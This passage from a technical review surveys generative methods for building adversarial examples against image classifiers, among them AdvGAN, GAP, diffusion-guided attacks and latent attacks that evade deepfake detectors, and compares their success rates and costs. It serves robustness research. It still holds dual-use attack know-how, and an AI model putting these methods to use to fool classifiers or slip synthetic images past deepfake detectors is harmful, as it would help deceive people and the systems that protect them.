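5. The gradient of the weighted sum passes back through the target model and the discriminator, and changes only the generator's parameters.

For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, Xiao and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's logit loss, which avoids the uneven gradients of a loss on probabilities.

They also tested how much each term contributes on MNIST, with the same L∞ budget of 0.3 each time:

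| Generator's loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ plus the L2 length of the perturbation | 86.2% |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ plus $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$ | 91.1% |
| All three terms | 98.3% |

The first version resembles the ATN loss without the reranking. It penalises every perturbation, however small, so the penalty always works against the attack. Replacing this penalty with the hinge leaves perturbations smaller than $c$ unpenalised, which probably explains the gain of five points.

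The additional seven points from the discriminator are harder to explain, since requiring realistic images should make the attack more difficult. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) tried a similar combination for universal perturbations and got worse results than with the attack loss alone. Xiao and colleagues' result comes from small images of digits, so it's weak evidence that a discriminator helps attacks in general.

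Xiao and colleagues call their main setting "semi-whitebox", meaning that the attacker needs the target model's gradients to train the generator but no access to the model afterwards. If the owner later retrains the model, the generator still fits the old version.

For a black-box target, AdvGAN trains the generator against a copy of the target. In the static version, the attacker first trains the copy to reproduce the target's outputs on ordinary images, and then trains the generator. On two CIFAR-10 models, this attack succeeded on only 10.3% and 13.3% of images. In the dynamic version, the attacker sends new adversarial examples to the target after each generator update and trains the copy on the target's outputs. Success rose to 78.5% and 81.8%. Evidently, a copy that matches the target on ordinary images can still differ from it on adversarial examples, and a generator trained against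 a fixed copy exploits the copy's errors. The dynamic version requires extra queries throughout training.

### Fixed budgets

AdvGAN's hinge discourages large perturbations without ruling them out. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) also puts a distance term in the objective, and contrasts this with the approach of Poursaeed and colleagues, who leave distance out of the loss and rescale the generator's output. Their method, GAP, multiplies the raw perturbation by

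$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|G_\theta(x)\|}\Big)$$

so that no perturbation can exceed the budget. The same network can produce both kinds of perturbation. If it receives the image, the perturbation depends on the image, and if it receives a fixed pattern of random noise, the result is universal.

For a targeted attack, GAP's training loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy towards the target label. For an untargeted attack, Poursaeed and colleagues either negate the logarithm and use the correct label, or target the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. They found little difference between these two options.

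The way a generator enforces its budget affects what it can learn. Suppose the budget is $\varepsilon=0.1$ in the L∞ norm and the raw perturbation is $(0.20,\ 0.05)$. GAP rescales the whole perturbation to $(0.10,\ 0.025)$, which shrinks the second value even though it was already within the budget. Clipping each value separately gives $(0.10,\ 0.05)$, but the clipped value has a gradient of zero, so the generator gets no signal about how to change it. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses $\varepsilon\tanh(\cdot)$ instead. Raw outputs of 2 and 0.5 become about 0.096 and 0.046, and both have nonzero gradients. Carlini and Wagner also used tanh, to keep colours in the valid range.

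### The amortisation gap

Even with the best parameters, a generator's average loss cannot exceed the average of the per-input maxima:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x+G_\theta(x)),\,y\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The difference between the two sides is the smallest amortisation gap that the generator's architecture allows.

An example with two inputs of two values each shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the loss is linear near each input, with gradient $(2,-1)$ at the first and $(-1,2)$ at the second, and the L∞ budget is $\varepsilon=0.1$. The best perturbation for the first input is $(0.1,-0.1)$, which raises its loss by $0.2+0.1=0.3$. The best for the second is $(-0.1,\ 0.1)$, which also raises its loss by 0.3. If both inputs must share one perturbation, the average gradient $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ determines the best choice,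 $(0.1,\ 0.1)$. This raises each loss by only $0.2-0.1=0.1$, which is 0.2 less than with separate perturbations.

Using the first input's perturbation on the second would be even worse, because it would lower the loss by 0.3. A generator that receives the input can avoid both problems if it can distinguish the two inputs, because it can then output a different perturbation for each and close the gap.

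A generator that can't reliably tell inputs apart may do better by using the same perturbation for all of them. Suppose the matching perturbation gains 0.3, the wrong one loses 0.3, and a shared one gains 0.1. If the generator identifies the input correctly with probability $p$ and outputs the perturbation for the input it identifies, its average gain is $0.3p-0.3(1-p)=0.6p-0.3$, which exceeds 0.1 only if $p$ is above two thirds. This may partly explain why Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks used nearly the same perturbation for every image. They trained each network for only 6,400 steps, which may have been too few for it to learn to tell images apart reliably. Their own explanation is that their loss rewards preserving the ranking of the other labels, and a fixed change near the edges or corners is less likely to disturb that ranking.

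The generator has to learn how the gradient of the loss differs from one photograph to the next, which is harder than telling the photographs apart.

Poursaeed and colleagues' results show that perturbations can work much better when the generator takes the image as input. With an L∞ budget of 10 and ten randomly chosen target labels, their universal perturbations made Inception-v3, an image classifier, output the target label for 52.0% of images on average, compared with 89.1% for image-dependent perturbations. They also attacked a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, aiming for one fixed map of labels. With a budget of 5, 79.5% of pixels received the intended label under the universal perturbation and 87.0% under the image-dependent ones. With a budget of 20, the universal perturbation already reached 97.2%, which left little room for improvement, and the image-dependent ones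 reached 98.2%.

### Capacity, training and data

A real generator usually falls short of the per-input optimum by more than its architecture requires. Let $L^*$ be the average of the per-input maxima, $L_{\text{best}}$ the average loss with the best parameters for the architecture, $L_{\text{data}}$ the loss on new images with the parameters that are best on the training images, and $L_{\text{final}}$ the loss on new images with the parameters that training actually produced. Then

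$$L^*-L_{\text{final}}=(L^*-L_{\text{best}})+(L_{\text{best}}-L_{\text{data}})+(L_{\text{data}}-L_{\text{final}})$$

The first difference is due to limited capacity, the second to limited data and the third to imperfect training. The third can be negative because stopping training early sometimes improves the network's performance on new images.

GAP reports a shortfall that sharing does not explain. Against VGG-16, with an L∞ budget of 10 and no target label, the universal perturbation changed the labels of 83.7% of images, while the generator that takes the image as input changed only 80.8%. In principle, that generator could output the universal perturbation for every image, so it should never do worse. Either training failed to find good parameters or the architecture made that solution hard to express. The second explanation is plausible for convolutional networks, which apply the same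 operations everywhere in an image and so cannot easily produce a fixed pattern when the input image changes. Producing a fixed pattern from a fixed noise input is much easier.

Giving the generator more information does not necessarily help. Baluja and Fischer added the classifier's internal activations for the clean image to the input of their MNIST networks. The success rate rose in five of nine configurations and fell in four. This mixed result is not very surprising, because the classifier computes those activations from the same image the generator already receives.

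Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbations needed relatively little data to fool classifiers on new images. The one for VGG-16 changed the labels of 78.5% of the 10,000 images used to construct it and 78.3% of new ones. The one for GoogLeNet fooled the classifier on 78.9% of new images when constructed from the full set, and still on more than 30% when constructed from only 500 images, fewer than one per category. A generator that reads the image presumably needs more examples, because it has to learn a function from images to perturbations instead of a single pattern.

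An attacker can partly separate these causes. A generator that does much better on its training images than on new ones needs more data. If it does badly on both, the attacker can train it for longer or try a larger network. The attacker can also take a few gradient steps from the generator's output to see how much higher the loss on a particular image can go.

### One network per target

A targeted generator has to generalise over target labels as well as inputs. The early methods avoided this by training a separate network for each label, which Gu and colleagues describe as an inefficient use of parameters.

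Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, kept one network per label but changed its training objective. They argued that attacks aimed at a classifier's boundary between labels transfer badly because the boundary differs from model to model. Their generator, TTP, instead learns to alter images so that their features in a frozen, pretrained network resemble those of real images from the target category. They call the pretrained network a "discriminator", but unlike AdvGAN's, it is never trained to separate clean images from altered ones.

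At each training step, TTP takes a batch of ordinary photographs and a batch of photographs from the target category. It also makes a copy of the ordinary photographs with random changes, such as rotation, cropping or altered colours. The generator perturbs both sets, and a smoothing filter and clipping keep the results within the budget. The loss has three parts. The first compares the features of the altered images with those of the target images, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It adds the divergences in both directions because the measure is not symmetric. The second does the same for the randomly changed copies. The third compares the similarities among the altered images with those among the target images.

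Naseer and colleagues present TTP as independent of class-boundary information. This clearly holds when the frozen network was trained without labels, which TTP allows. When the network was trained on ImageNet's labels, its features have 1,000 entries, one for each category, which are presumably its category scores. In that case TTP resembles an ordinary targeted attack, except that the target is a realistic spread of probabilities instead of a single certain label.

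### One network for many targets

Yang and colleagues' C-GSP takes the target label as an input, in the form of a one-hot code with a 1 in the label's position and 0 everywhere else. A small mapping network turns this code into a vector, which the generator attaches to its internal representation at every position in the image. Each training step pairs randomly chosen images with randomly chosen target labels and lowers the cross-entropy towards those labels. The objective averages over images and labels, so one set of parameters has to work for every combination.

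The results get worse as the number of labels grows, so Yang and colleagues divide ImageNet's 1,000 categories among about 10 to 20 generators. Because similar labels interfered with one another during training, they group dissimilar labels together, judging similarity by the weights in the classifier's last layer. In one passage they attribute the decline to a single generator's limited capacity, and in another to the difficulty of getting the loss to converge. Dividing the labels would help with either problem, so its success does not show which one caused the decline.

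Yang and colleagues also amplified C-GSP's perturbations and gave them to a classifier without any photograph. The classifier recognised the target category with high confidence, while perturbations from a per-input search behaved like noise. Baluja and Fischer's ghostly soccer ball was an early sign of this. A pattern that suggests the target category raises that category's score on many different images, so less is lost by sharing it between them. This would also help to explain why one network can produce perturbations for so many inputs.

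A one-hot code cannot describe a label that was absent from training, because the mapping network has learned nothing about that position in the list. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, replaced the code with a photograph of the target. Their generator, GAKer, extracts the photograph's features with a frozen network and inserts them into each block of the generator. Its loss is

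$$d\big(F(x'),\,F(x_t)\big)+0.5\,d\big(F(x'-x),\,F(x_t)\big)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $x_t$ is the target photograph, $F$ extracts features and $d$ is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The second term makes the perturbation on its own resemble the target, so GAKer trains directly for the property that Yang and colleagues found in C-GSP.

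Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 categories and tested it on the other 800. Against ResNet-50, the model used in training, it succeeded on 96.6% of attempts for the training categories and 41.7% for the new ones. C-GSP scored 87.1% and 0.05%. Its result on new categories mostly confirms that it was never designed for them. GAKer's drop of 55 points is more informative because it shows how much the generator still depends on having seen the target category in training.

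Training on more categories helped GAKer only up to a point. It did poorly on new categories when trained on 10 or 50, and when trained on 500 it reached 49.5% on a common set of 500 new categories. The quality of the photographs also mattered. Results improved up to 325 photographs per category and then fell slightly. Sun and colleagues started with the photographs that a classifier labelled most easily, so they suspect that larger sets include blurred or partly hidden objects.

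### Dual-Flow

*Dual-Flow* builds its generator from Stable Diffusion, a ready-made image model. Such a model can supply a velocity, the direction and speed at which an image should move at each point on the path between photograph and noise. *Dual-Flow* first uses the original model to move the photograph a quarter of the way towards noise in six steps. It then moves the image back in six steps with a fine-tuned copy that takes the target label as an input, and clips the result to the budget. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

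Only the return path needs training. At each step back, the algorithm estimates the finished image, clips it, measures the classifier's cross-entropy towards the target and updates the parameters. It then continues from the image it has just altered, so later steps train on the kind of image they will receive in use. In the same study, training instead on photographs with random noise added reduced the success rate against ResNet-152, the model used in training, from 92.4% to at most 55.4%.

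*Dual-Flow* also reports how several other attacks performed against the models they were optimised on, with eight target labels and a budget of 16/255. These include MIM, which is I-FGSM with momentum, and CGNC, a generator that takes a text description of the target.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| MIM, optimised for each image | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| C-GSP, one network for many targets | 93.4% | 93.2% |
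| CGNC, one network for many targets | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| CGNC, fine-tuned for each target | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Dual-Flow, one network for many targets | 90.1% | 92.4% |
| Dual-Flow, fine-tuned for each target | 91.4% | 93.7% |

The per-image search has a higher success rate than every generator on both models, as the inequality suggests, although the inequality concerns the loss rather than the success rate. The order reverses on models that the attacks did not use. Fine-tuning for a single target raises the success rate by almost three points for CGNC and just over one for Dual-Flow. Some of this gain may come from the extra training itself, since Dual-Flow's fine-tuning adds 10,000 steps to the original 50,000.

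## How are adversarial examples made with image-generating models?

AdvGAN and GAP train a network to fool a classifier. In the other kind of "generative" attack, the attacker takes a network trained only to produce realistic images and searches its outputs for one that the classifier gets wrong. The network provides a prior that favours realistic images, but the attacker usually still has to search for each adversarial example separately.

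Early attacks of this kind used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a latent code, a short list of random numbers, into an image. The generator is trained against a discriminator, as in AdvGAN, but it isn't trained to fool a classifier. A GAN that generates 28-by-28 images of digits may need a code of only 64 numbers, and most random codes produce something like a digit, whereas almost every random choice of the 784 pixel values looks like static.

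A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over tens or hundreds of steps, with a label or text prompt determining what the image shows. The attacker can change the starting noise or any of the partly denoised states.

If $g(z,y)$ is the image that the model draws from code $z$ when asked for label $y$, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{z}\ \ell\big(f(g(z,y)),\,y\big)$$

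There is no perturbation budget here. The attacker relies on the image model to keep the picture recognisable as $y$.

### Searching near an existing image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN on MNIST digits, together with an inverter $I$, a second network that estimates the latent code of a given image. For an image $x$, they look for the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer:

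$$z^*=\arg\min_{z}\ \|z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(g(z))\neq f(x)$$

The search draws 5,000 random codes close to $I(x)$, turns each into an image and queries the classifier. If no label changes, it widens the range by 0.01 and tries again. Once some codes change the label, it keeps the one closest to $I(x)$. A coarse-to-fine version gave similar results about four times as fast. The search uses only predicted labels, so it also works on random forests, which have no gradients.

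Zhao and colleagues report the distance travelled in latent space rather than a success rate, which would mean little for a search that keeps widening until a label changes. On 100 test digits, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with 98.71% accuracy. Distance also rose with accuracy across 80 other digit classifiers. Zhao and colleagues propose using it to compare classifiers without labelled data.

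The longer distances may have another cause. A perfect classifier would change its answer only when the drawing had become a different digit, and the search would still return that drawing as an adversarial example. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes preserve the class, and that some of their images seem to no longer belong to their original class. They also attacked a classifier that separates churches from towers, and one of the changes they describe turned a tree into a tower, so "tower" was arguably a correct answer for that image.

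Their human study doesn't settle the matter. It covered 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question. Participants thought 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, and 71% of those made against LeNet. In 78% of responses, they found the changes more natural than FGSM's. But they judged only how natural the images looked and which was closer to the original, and did not name the digit they saw.

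Later researchers mostly changed the search method. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses gradient descent on the latent code and reports smaller visible changes than an earlier GAN-based search. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves a population of codes, which again requires no gradients.

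### Making an image from scratch

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, made adversarial examples without starting from an original image. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that the classifier labels differently from a person. This definition includes images altered by successful small perturbations. It also includes unaltered photographs that the classifier mislabels, which Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, call natural adversarial samples.

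Song and colleagues used an AC-GAN, a GAN that takes a label as well as a code and that comes with an auxiliary classifier $c$. Suppose the attacker wants a 3 that the target model reads as an 8. With $y$ for the intended label, $t$ for the target label and $z^0$ for a random starting code of $m$ numbers, they solve

$$\min_z\ -\log f\big(t\mid g(z,y)\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\eta,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c\big(y\mid g(z,y)\big)$$

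The first term raises the probability that the target model assigns to "8". The second penalises any entry of the code that moves more than $\eta$ from its starting value. Without this penalty, every search for a given label might end at the same image. The third keeps the auxiliary classifier's probability for "3" high.

Five crowd workers then labelled each image or rejected it as belonging to no class, and the majority vote counted as the true label. On ordinary MNIST digits, these votes matched the known label 99.6% of the time.

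Song and colleagues first attacked two certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change the classifier's label for certain images. For each digit, they made 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong. They counted an image as a success if people gave it the intended label, which happened for 86.6% of the images against one defence and 88.8% against the other. The proofs limit the success rate of any perturbation attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1 to 35.0% and 5.8%, respectively. The proofs remain valid because the new images are outside that budget.

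Targeted attacks succeeded 85.2% of the time against Mądry and colleagues' robust digit classifier, and 84.2% and 91.1% of the time against similarly trained classifiers of house numbers and faces, respectively. The best published attack with small perturbations had reached 10.4% against the digit classifier, although it was untargeted.

Both methods optimise every example separately, one by random sampling and the other by gradient descent. An attacker can avoid this by training the image model itself to produce adversarial images. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) adds a term to a GAN's training loss that rewards the generator for images the target model misclassifies. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trains a diffusion model on attacked images, so that ordinary sampling produces adversarial ones. The drop in the classifier's accuracy was proportional to the share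 of attacked images in the diffusion model's training data.

### DiffAttack

DiffAttack, the method by Chen and colleagues that optimises the latent of one photograph in Stable Diffusion, brings the original image back. It proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker compresses the photograph and runs the denoising process in reverse for 5 of its 20 steps. This is called DDIM inversion. The result is a slightly noisy latent, from which normal denoising would nearly recover the photograph.
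2. The model denoises the latent into an image, and a surrogate classifier computes the cross-entropy loss.
3. Two further losses use the model's attention maps, which record how strongly parts of the image relate to the prompt and to each other.
4. The gradient of the combined loss passes back through the classifier and the denoising steps, and the attacker updates the latent.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 thirty times. The first attention loss is meant to improve transfer to other classifiers. The attacker prompts Stable Diffusion with the name of the photograph's category, and the model's cross-attention maps show which parts of the picture respond to that word. DiffAttack evens out these maps so that the diffusion model also fails to locate the object. Chen and colleagues hope that an image that confuses this model too will fool more classifiers. The gain was small in their test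 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The other classifiers' average accuracy was 70.0% with neither the prompt nor this loss, 66.5% with the prompt alone, and 65.4% with both.

The second attention loss preserves the picture's structure. Self-attention maps show which regions of an image resemble each other, and DiffAttack penalises any departure from the maps of an unaltered copy. However, the number of inverted steps mattered much more. Reducing it from 10 to 5 lowered the images' FID from 97.9 to 66.7. Adding the self-attention loss and a more accurate initial reconstruction lowered it only to 62.3, while the original photographs scored 57.8. This makes sense because diffusion models settle the layout early in denoising and the details late, so an attacker who inverts only a few steps can't easily change the layout.

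The generator's prior also limits how far the attack can lower accuracy. DiffAttack left ResNet-50 with 3.7% accuracy and Inception-v3 with 13.9%, even when each was the surrogate used to craft the examples, while most pixel-based attacks reduced both to about zero.

Another option is to search over the prompt. *SD-NAE* optimises the class name's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Chen and colleagues had also tried altering text embeddings, but found that the results transferred poorly.

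### Guidance during sampling

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, steer the image while the diffusion model is drawing it. The model starts from noise and draws an image with label $y$. After each denoising step, AdvDiff moves the result slightly towards a wrong label $t$:

$$x^*_{k-1}=x_{k-1}+\sigma_k^2\,s\,\nabla\log p_f\big(t\mid x_{k-1}\big)$$

Here $x_{k-1}$ is the ordinary output of step $k$, $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the noise at that step, $s$ sets the strength and $p_f$ is the target model's probability. When the image is finished, the attacker uses the target model's gradient on that image to adjust the starting noise, and generates the image again. Dai and colleagues ran five such rounds for ImageNet and ten for MNIST. The diffusion model needs no extra training, but the attacker must compute a new series of gradients for each example.

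AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of ImageNet images, compared with 96.8% for a search in BigGAN's latent space and 92.8% for DiffAttack. Dai and colleagues argue that GANs are poorly suited to this kind of attack because their latent codes are short, so a small change to a code can alter the whole picture, and because GANs are not trained on such altered codes. A diffusion model, such as the one AdvDiff uses, spreads the change over many small steps.

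*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one behind DiffAttack) runs a short PGD attack inside every denoising step. It keeps each perturbation smaller than the noise at that step, so that later denoising can remove conspicuous traces. AdvDiffuser can also start from a photograph. It then uses Grad-CAM, which marks the regions a classifier's decision depends on, and blends the original photograph back into those regions at every step. This is meant to protect the main object and keep the changes in the background. However, Grad-CAM finds these regions using the classifier under attack, so if that classifier recognises sharks by the sea around them, AdvDiffuser will protect the sea.

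AdvDiffuser attacked the same face classifier as Song and colleagues and succeeded with 99.1% of images made from scratch, compared with 91.1% for the AC-GAN. Song and colleagues reported the 91.1% after human labelling, so the two figures aren't comparable if the 99.1% counts only the classifier's mistakes.

Collins and colleagues doubt that AdvDiff-style guidance produces anything new. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on noisy images, so their gradients tend to point to the nearest small perturbation that changes the label, while the diffusion model pulls the image back towards realism. The result is a normal image with a faint perturbation on top. The image-quality figures from Dai and colleagues fit this account. AdvDiff's images had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.96, where 1 means identical, presumably measured against what the model would have generated without the attack.

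Collins and colleagues change the guidance in two ways. They average the classifier's output over rotated, cropped and shifted copies of the estimated final image, which weakens faint perturbations. They also steer the diffusion model towards pictures that combine the true class with the wrong one, because natural mistakes often come from such mixed cues. They report white-box success comparable to the best existing attacks and much better transfer. But people may dispute the true label of a picture that combines two classes.

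### Attacks on deepfake detectors

Some of the strongest recent results come from attacks on deepfake detectors, classifiers that separate synthetic images from real photographs. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from DDIM inversion, as DiffAttack does, but alters the latent at only the first or second of 20 steps. It drops the cross-attention loss, which depends on the diffusion model's ability to recognise the object, and uses a description from a vision-language model as the prompt. It also adds techniques from pixel-based attacks, including momentum, random changes to the image and the use of several surrogate models at once. The limit on the change to the latent starts at 0.05 and rises to 0.3, so that images that are easy to attack change less.

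In a test with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a DenseNet-121 target, they compared this with pixel-based attacks:

| Attack | Success on DenseNet-121 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-based, budget 4/255 | 5.2% | 0.86 |
| Pixel-based, budget 8/255 | 15.4% | 0.79 |
| Pixel-based, budget 16/255 | 43.4% | 0.60 |
| Latent optimisation | 100% | 0.78 |

The latent attack succeeded more than six times as often, with nearly the same similarity to the original image. It also won a 13-team competition in 2025 that scored entries by multiplying success by SSIM, but it beat the runner-up by only about 1% (2,740 to 2,709).

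A synthetic image that has passed through Stable Diffusion is still synthetic, however much it has changed, so its true label in this task stays the same. Pei and colleagues therefore only had to keep the image similar to the original. In an attack on a classifier of animals or digits, changing the image could also change its true label.

### Is the label still correct?

If the perturbation budget is small enough, an altered image keeps the original's label, because a change that people can barely see won't turn a cat into a dog. An image generated from scratch has no original, so its only label is the class that the attacker asked the model to draw. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) states the assumption behind Song and colleagues' method, that a perfect GAN always draws a natural image of the requested class.

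Image-generating models sometimes draw something other than what was requested, and attacks select for these images because the classifier's label differs from the requested one. Suppose an image model draws the wrong digit in 20 of 1,000 images, and a classifier is 99% accurate. The classifier will mislabel about 10 of the correct drawings and correctly label nearly all of the 20 wrong ones. About two thirds of the apparent adversarial examples would then be errors by the image model. A directed search finds many more of the classifier's mistakes than generating images at random does, but it can also find more of the image model's mistakes.

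Song and colleagues argue, under strong assumptions, that the classifier is usually at fault. Their overall results support this, but the digit 1 was a clear exception. Workers recognised only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images meant to be 1s in the attacks on the two certified defences, compared with over 96% of the 8s.

Human labelling is the only check that measures the right thing directly, provided that people name what they see. Asking whether an image looks real gives a different answer. When Song and colleagues showed workers one of their images beside a real digit, the workers picked out the artificial one 76.8% of the time for the first defence. Most of those images still had the right label. (PGD images with a similar success rate were easier to spot, at 92.9%.)

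A majority vote also hides disagreement, since an image passes even if three workers see a 3 and two see an 8. The method is hard to extend to datasets with more ambiguous labels. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces because workers find these labels less ambiguous than CIFAR-10's ten categories. ImageNet has a thousand categories, many of them dog breeds that most people can't tell apart.

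Image-quality scores are much cheaper. Dai and colleagues use them to estimate how many successes are real, relying on precision (roughly, how many generated images resemble real ones) and recall (how much of the variety of real images the generated ones cover):

| Images | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, no attack | 19.3 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| BigGAN, latent search | 25.4 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
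| Diffusion model, no attack | 12.3 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiffuser (their own version) | 26.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DiffAttack | 20.5 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiff | 16.2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

They interpret the rise in BigGAN's recall as a sign of flipped labels, meaning images that actually show the target class. This is plausible, but recall is a weak test of it, because higher recall is normally better and could also result from more varied images. None of these scores uses the requested label, so a flawless picture of a dog counts as a good image even if the attacker asked for a cat.

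Another weakness of FID is that it compares features from an Inception network, which an adversarial image may also fool. Dai and colleagues noticed this problem with the Inception Score, a related measure. SSIM compares each image with its original, so it is more informative about the label when the similarity is very high. A score of 0.78 is hard to interpret, because a few pixels that close the gaps in a 3 can make it an 8, while a new background may change most of a photograph without changing its label.

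A second classifier could check the label automatically, but adversarial examples often transfer between models, so the second classifier may make the same mistake as the target and reject a valid example. It is also likely to accept invalid examples if the attacker uses it during the search, because the search can find images that fool it. Song and colleagues used their auxiliary classifier this way. They hoped its errors would be largely unrelated to the target model's, but about half of their generated 1s still failed the human check.

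Researchers can have people label a random sample of an attack's apparent successes instead of every image. If 87% of the successes are valid, a sample of 200 would estimate that share to within about five percentage points, and would take 1,000 answers with five workers per image. Multiplying the raw success rate by the estimated valid share gives a figure comparable with Song and colleagues'.

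## When is a trained generator cheaper?

A trained generator saves computation on every input, but the attacker has to train it first. Let $C$ be the cost of training, $c_{\text{gen}}$ the cost of running the generator on one input, and $c_{\text{opt}}$ the cost of a separate search for one input. For $N$ inputs, the generator costs $C+Nc_{\text{gen}}$ in total and the searches cost $Nc_{\text{opt}}$. The two totals are equal at

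$$N^*=\frac{C}{c_{\text{opt}}-c_{\text{gen}}}$$

which is the training cost divided by the saving per input. With fewer than $N^*$ inputs, searching is cheaper, and with more, the generator is. If running the generator costs as much as a search, it never breaks even. The costs can be in seconds, money or passes through the target model, as long as they are all in the same unit.

### An example with ImageNet

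Baluja and Fischer trained each of their ImageNet networks for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images. Each image needed one forward-and-backward pass through the target model to compute the attack loss and its gradient, so training took 128,000 passes. A gradient-based search uses one such pass per step. At 10 steps per image, the search uses as many passes as the generator's training after $128{,}000/10=12{,}800$ images. At 300 steps, which Wang and colleagues allow for targeted attacks, it does so after about 427. All of these images must have the same target label, since each network is trained for only one.

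This estimate leaves out the generator's computation. As a rule of thumb, running a network and computing the gradient for its input takes twice as much computation as running it alone, and computing gradients for its parameters as well takes three times as much. Suppose the generator is as large as the classifier, and let one unit be the computation needed to run either one once. Each training image then takes 3 units for the generator, 2 for the classifier, and 1 more for the classifier's output on the clean image, which the reranking function requires. Training takes $6\times128{,}000=768{,}000$ units, each search step takes 2, and each use of the generator takes 1.

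| Search steps per image | Break-even, counting only passes through the target | Break-even, counting the generator too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (FGSM) | 128,000 images | 768,000 images |
| 10 | 12,800 images | about 40,400 images |
| 300 | about 427 images | about 1,280 images |

Baluja and Fischer expected their generator networks to be faster than FGSM once trained, provided the networks were not much larger than the target model. By the rule of thumb, a generator that takes twice as much computation to run as the classifier would be no faster than FGSM.

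The estimate also leaves out the search for good training settings. Baluja and Fischer ran a series of trials of 1,600 steps each, so four trials took as much compute as training one final network. They used only one target label in these trials and applied the resulting settings to all 20 of their ImageNet networks, which spread the compute for the search across them.

Finally, the formula assumes that both attacks work equally well. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compares a per-input attack with the targeted generator TTP, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target. The two performed about equally with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, but at a budget of 8, the per-input attack succeeded 44.8% of the time and TTP 38.6%. According to the paper, this is because generators rely on recognisable patterns from the target category, which are harder to fit into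 a small budget.

An attacker who can check the results can run the generator first and search only where it fails. If the generator succeeds on a share $s$ of inputs, this reduces the average computation per input by $s\,c_{\text{opt}}-c_{\text{gen}}$ compared with searching on every input. With $s=0.8$ and 10-step searches, the simple break-even estimate rises from 12,800 images to 16,000. A moderate failure rate therefore affects the estimate much less than the number of search steps does, at least when the search can succeed where the generator failed.

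### AdvGAN's timing table

Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, while FGSM took 0.06 seconds and an optimisation attack took over three hours. They acknowledge that AdvGAN also needs training time, which these timings exclude.

The missing training time makes a large difference to the comparison with FGSM but very little to the comparison with the optimisation attack. If training took ten minutes, AdvGAN would make up that time against the optimisation attack after at most 56 examples, because the optimisation attack took at least 10.8 seconds per example. AdvGAN saves at most 0.06 seconds per thousand examples compared with FGSM, so it would need at least 10 million examples to make up the same ten minutes.

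The three hours are also the time for one slow method, which minimises the size of the perturbation together with the attack loss, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. It took as long per example as FGSM would take for 180,000 examples. If each step took as long as FGSM, PGD with 40 steps would need about 2.4 seconds for all 1,000 examples. The searches are independent of each other, so a graphics processor can run many in parallel, contrary to Xiao and colleagues' objection that the optimisation handles only one example at a time.

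AdvGAN's advantage over iterative attacks in general is therefore much smaller than the table suggests.

### More recent timings

*PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), which extends AdvGAN with a generator that builds up its perturbation over several rounds, has a fairer set of baselines. It reports the number of images per second for several attacks on the same type of graphics card:

| Attack | Inception-v3 as surrogate | Inception-ResNet-v2 as surrogate |
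|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 176.5 | 76.1 |
| MI-FGSM (I-FGSM with momentum) | 42.7 | 16.4 |
| PGD | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| PAR-AdvGAN | 335.5 | 332.8 |

The gradient attacks ran less than half as fast on Inception-ResNet-v2 as on Inception-v3, whereas the generator's speed hardly changed, because it doesn't run the classifier when generating images. With Inception-v3, every hour of training adds about 20,000 images to the break-even number against PGD and about 1.3 million against FGSM. With Inception-ResNet-v2, it adds about 7,600 and 355,000. However, an hour of training covers fewer steps when the classifier is slower, so the generator's advantage with slower classifiers is smaller than these figures suggest.

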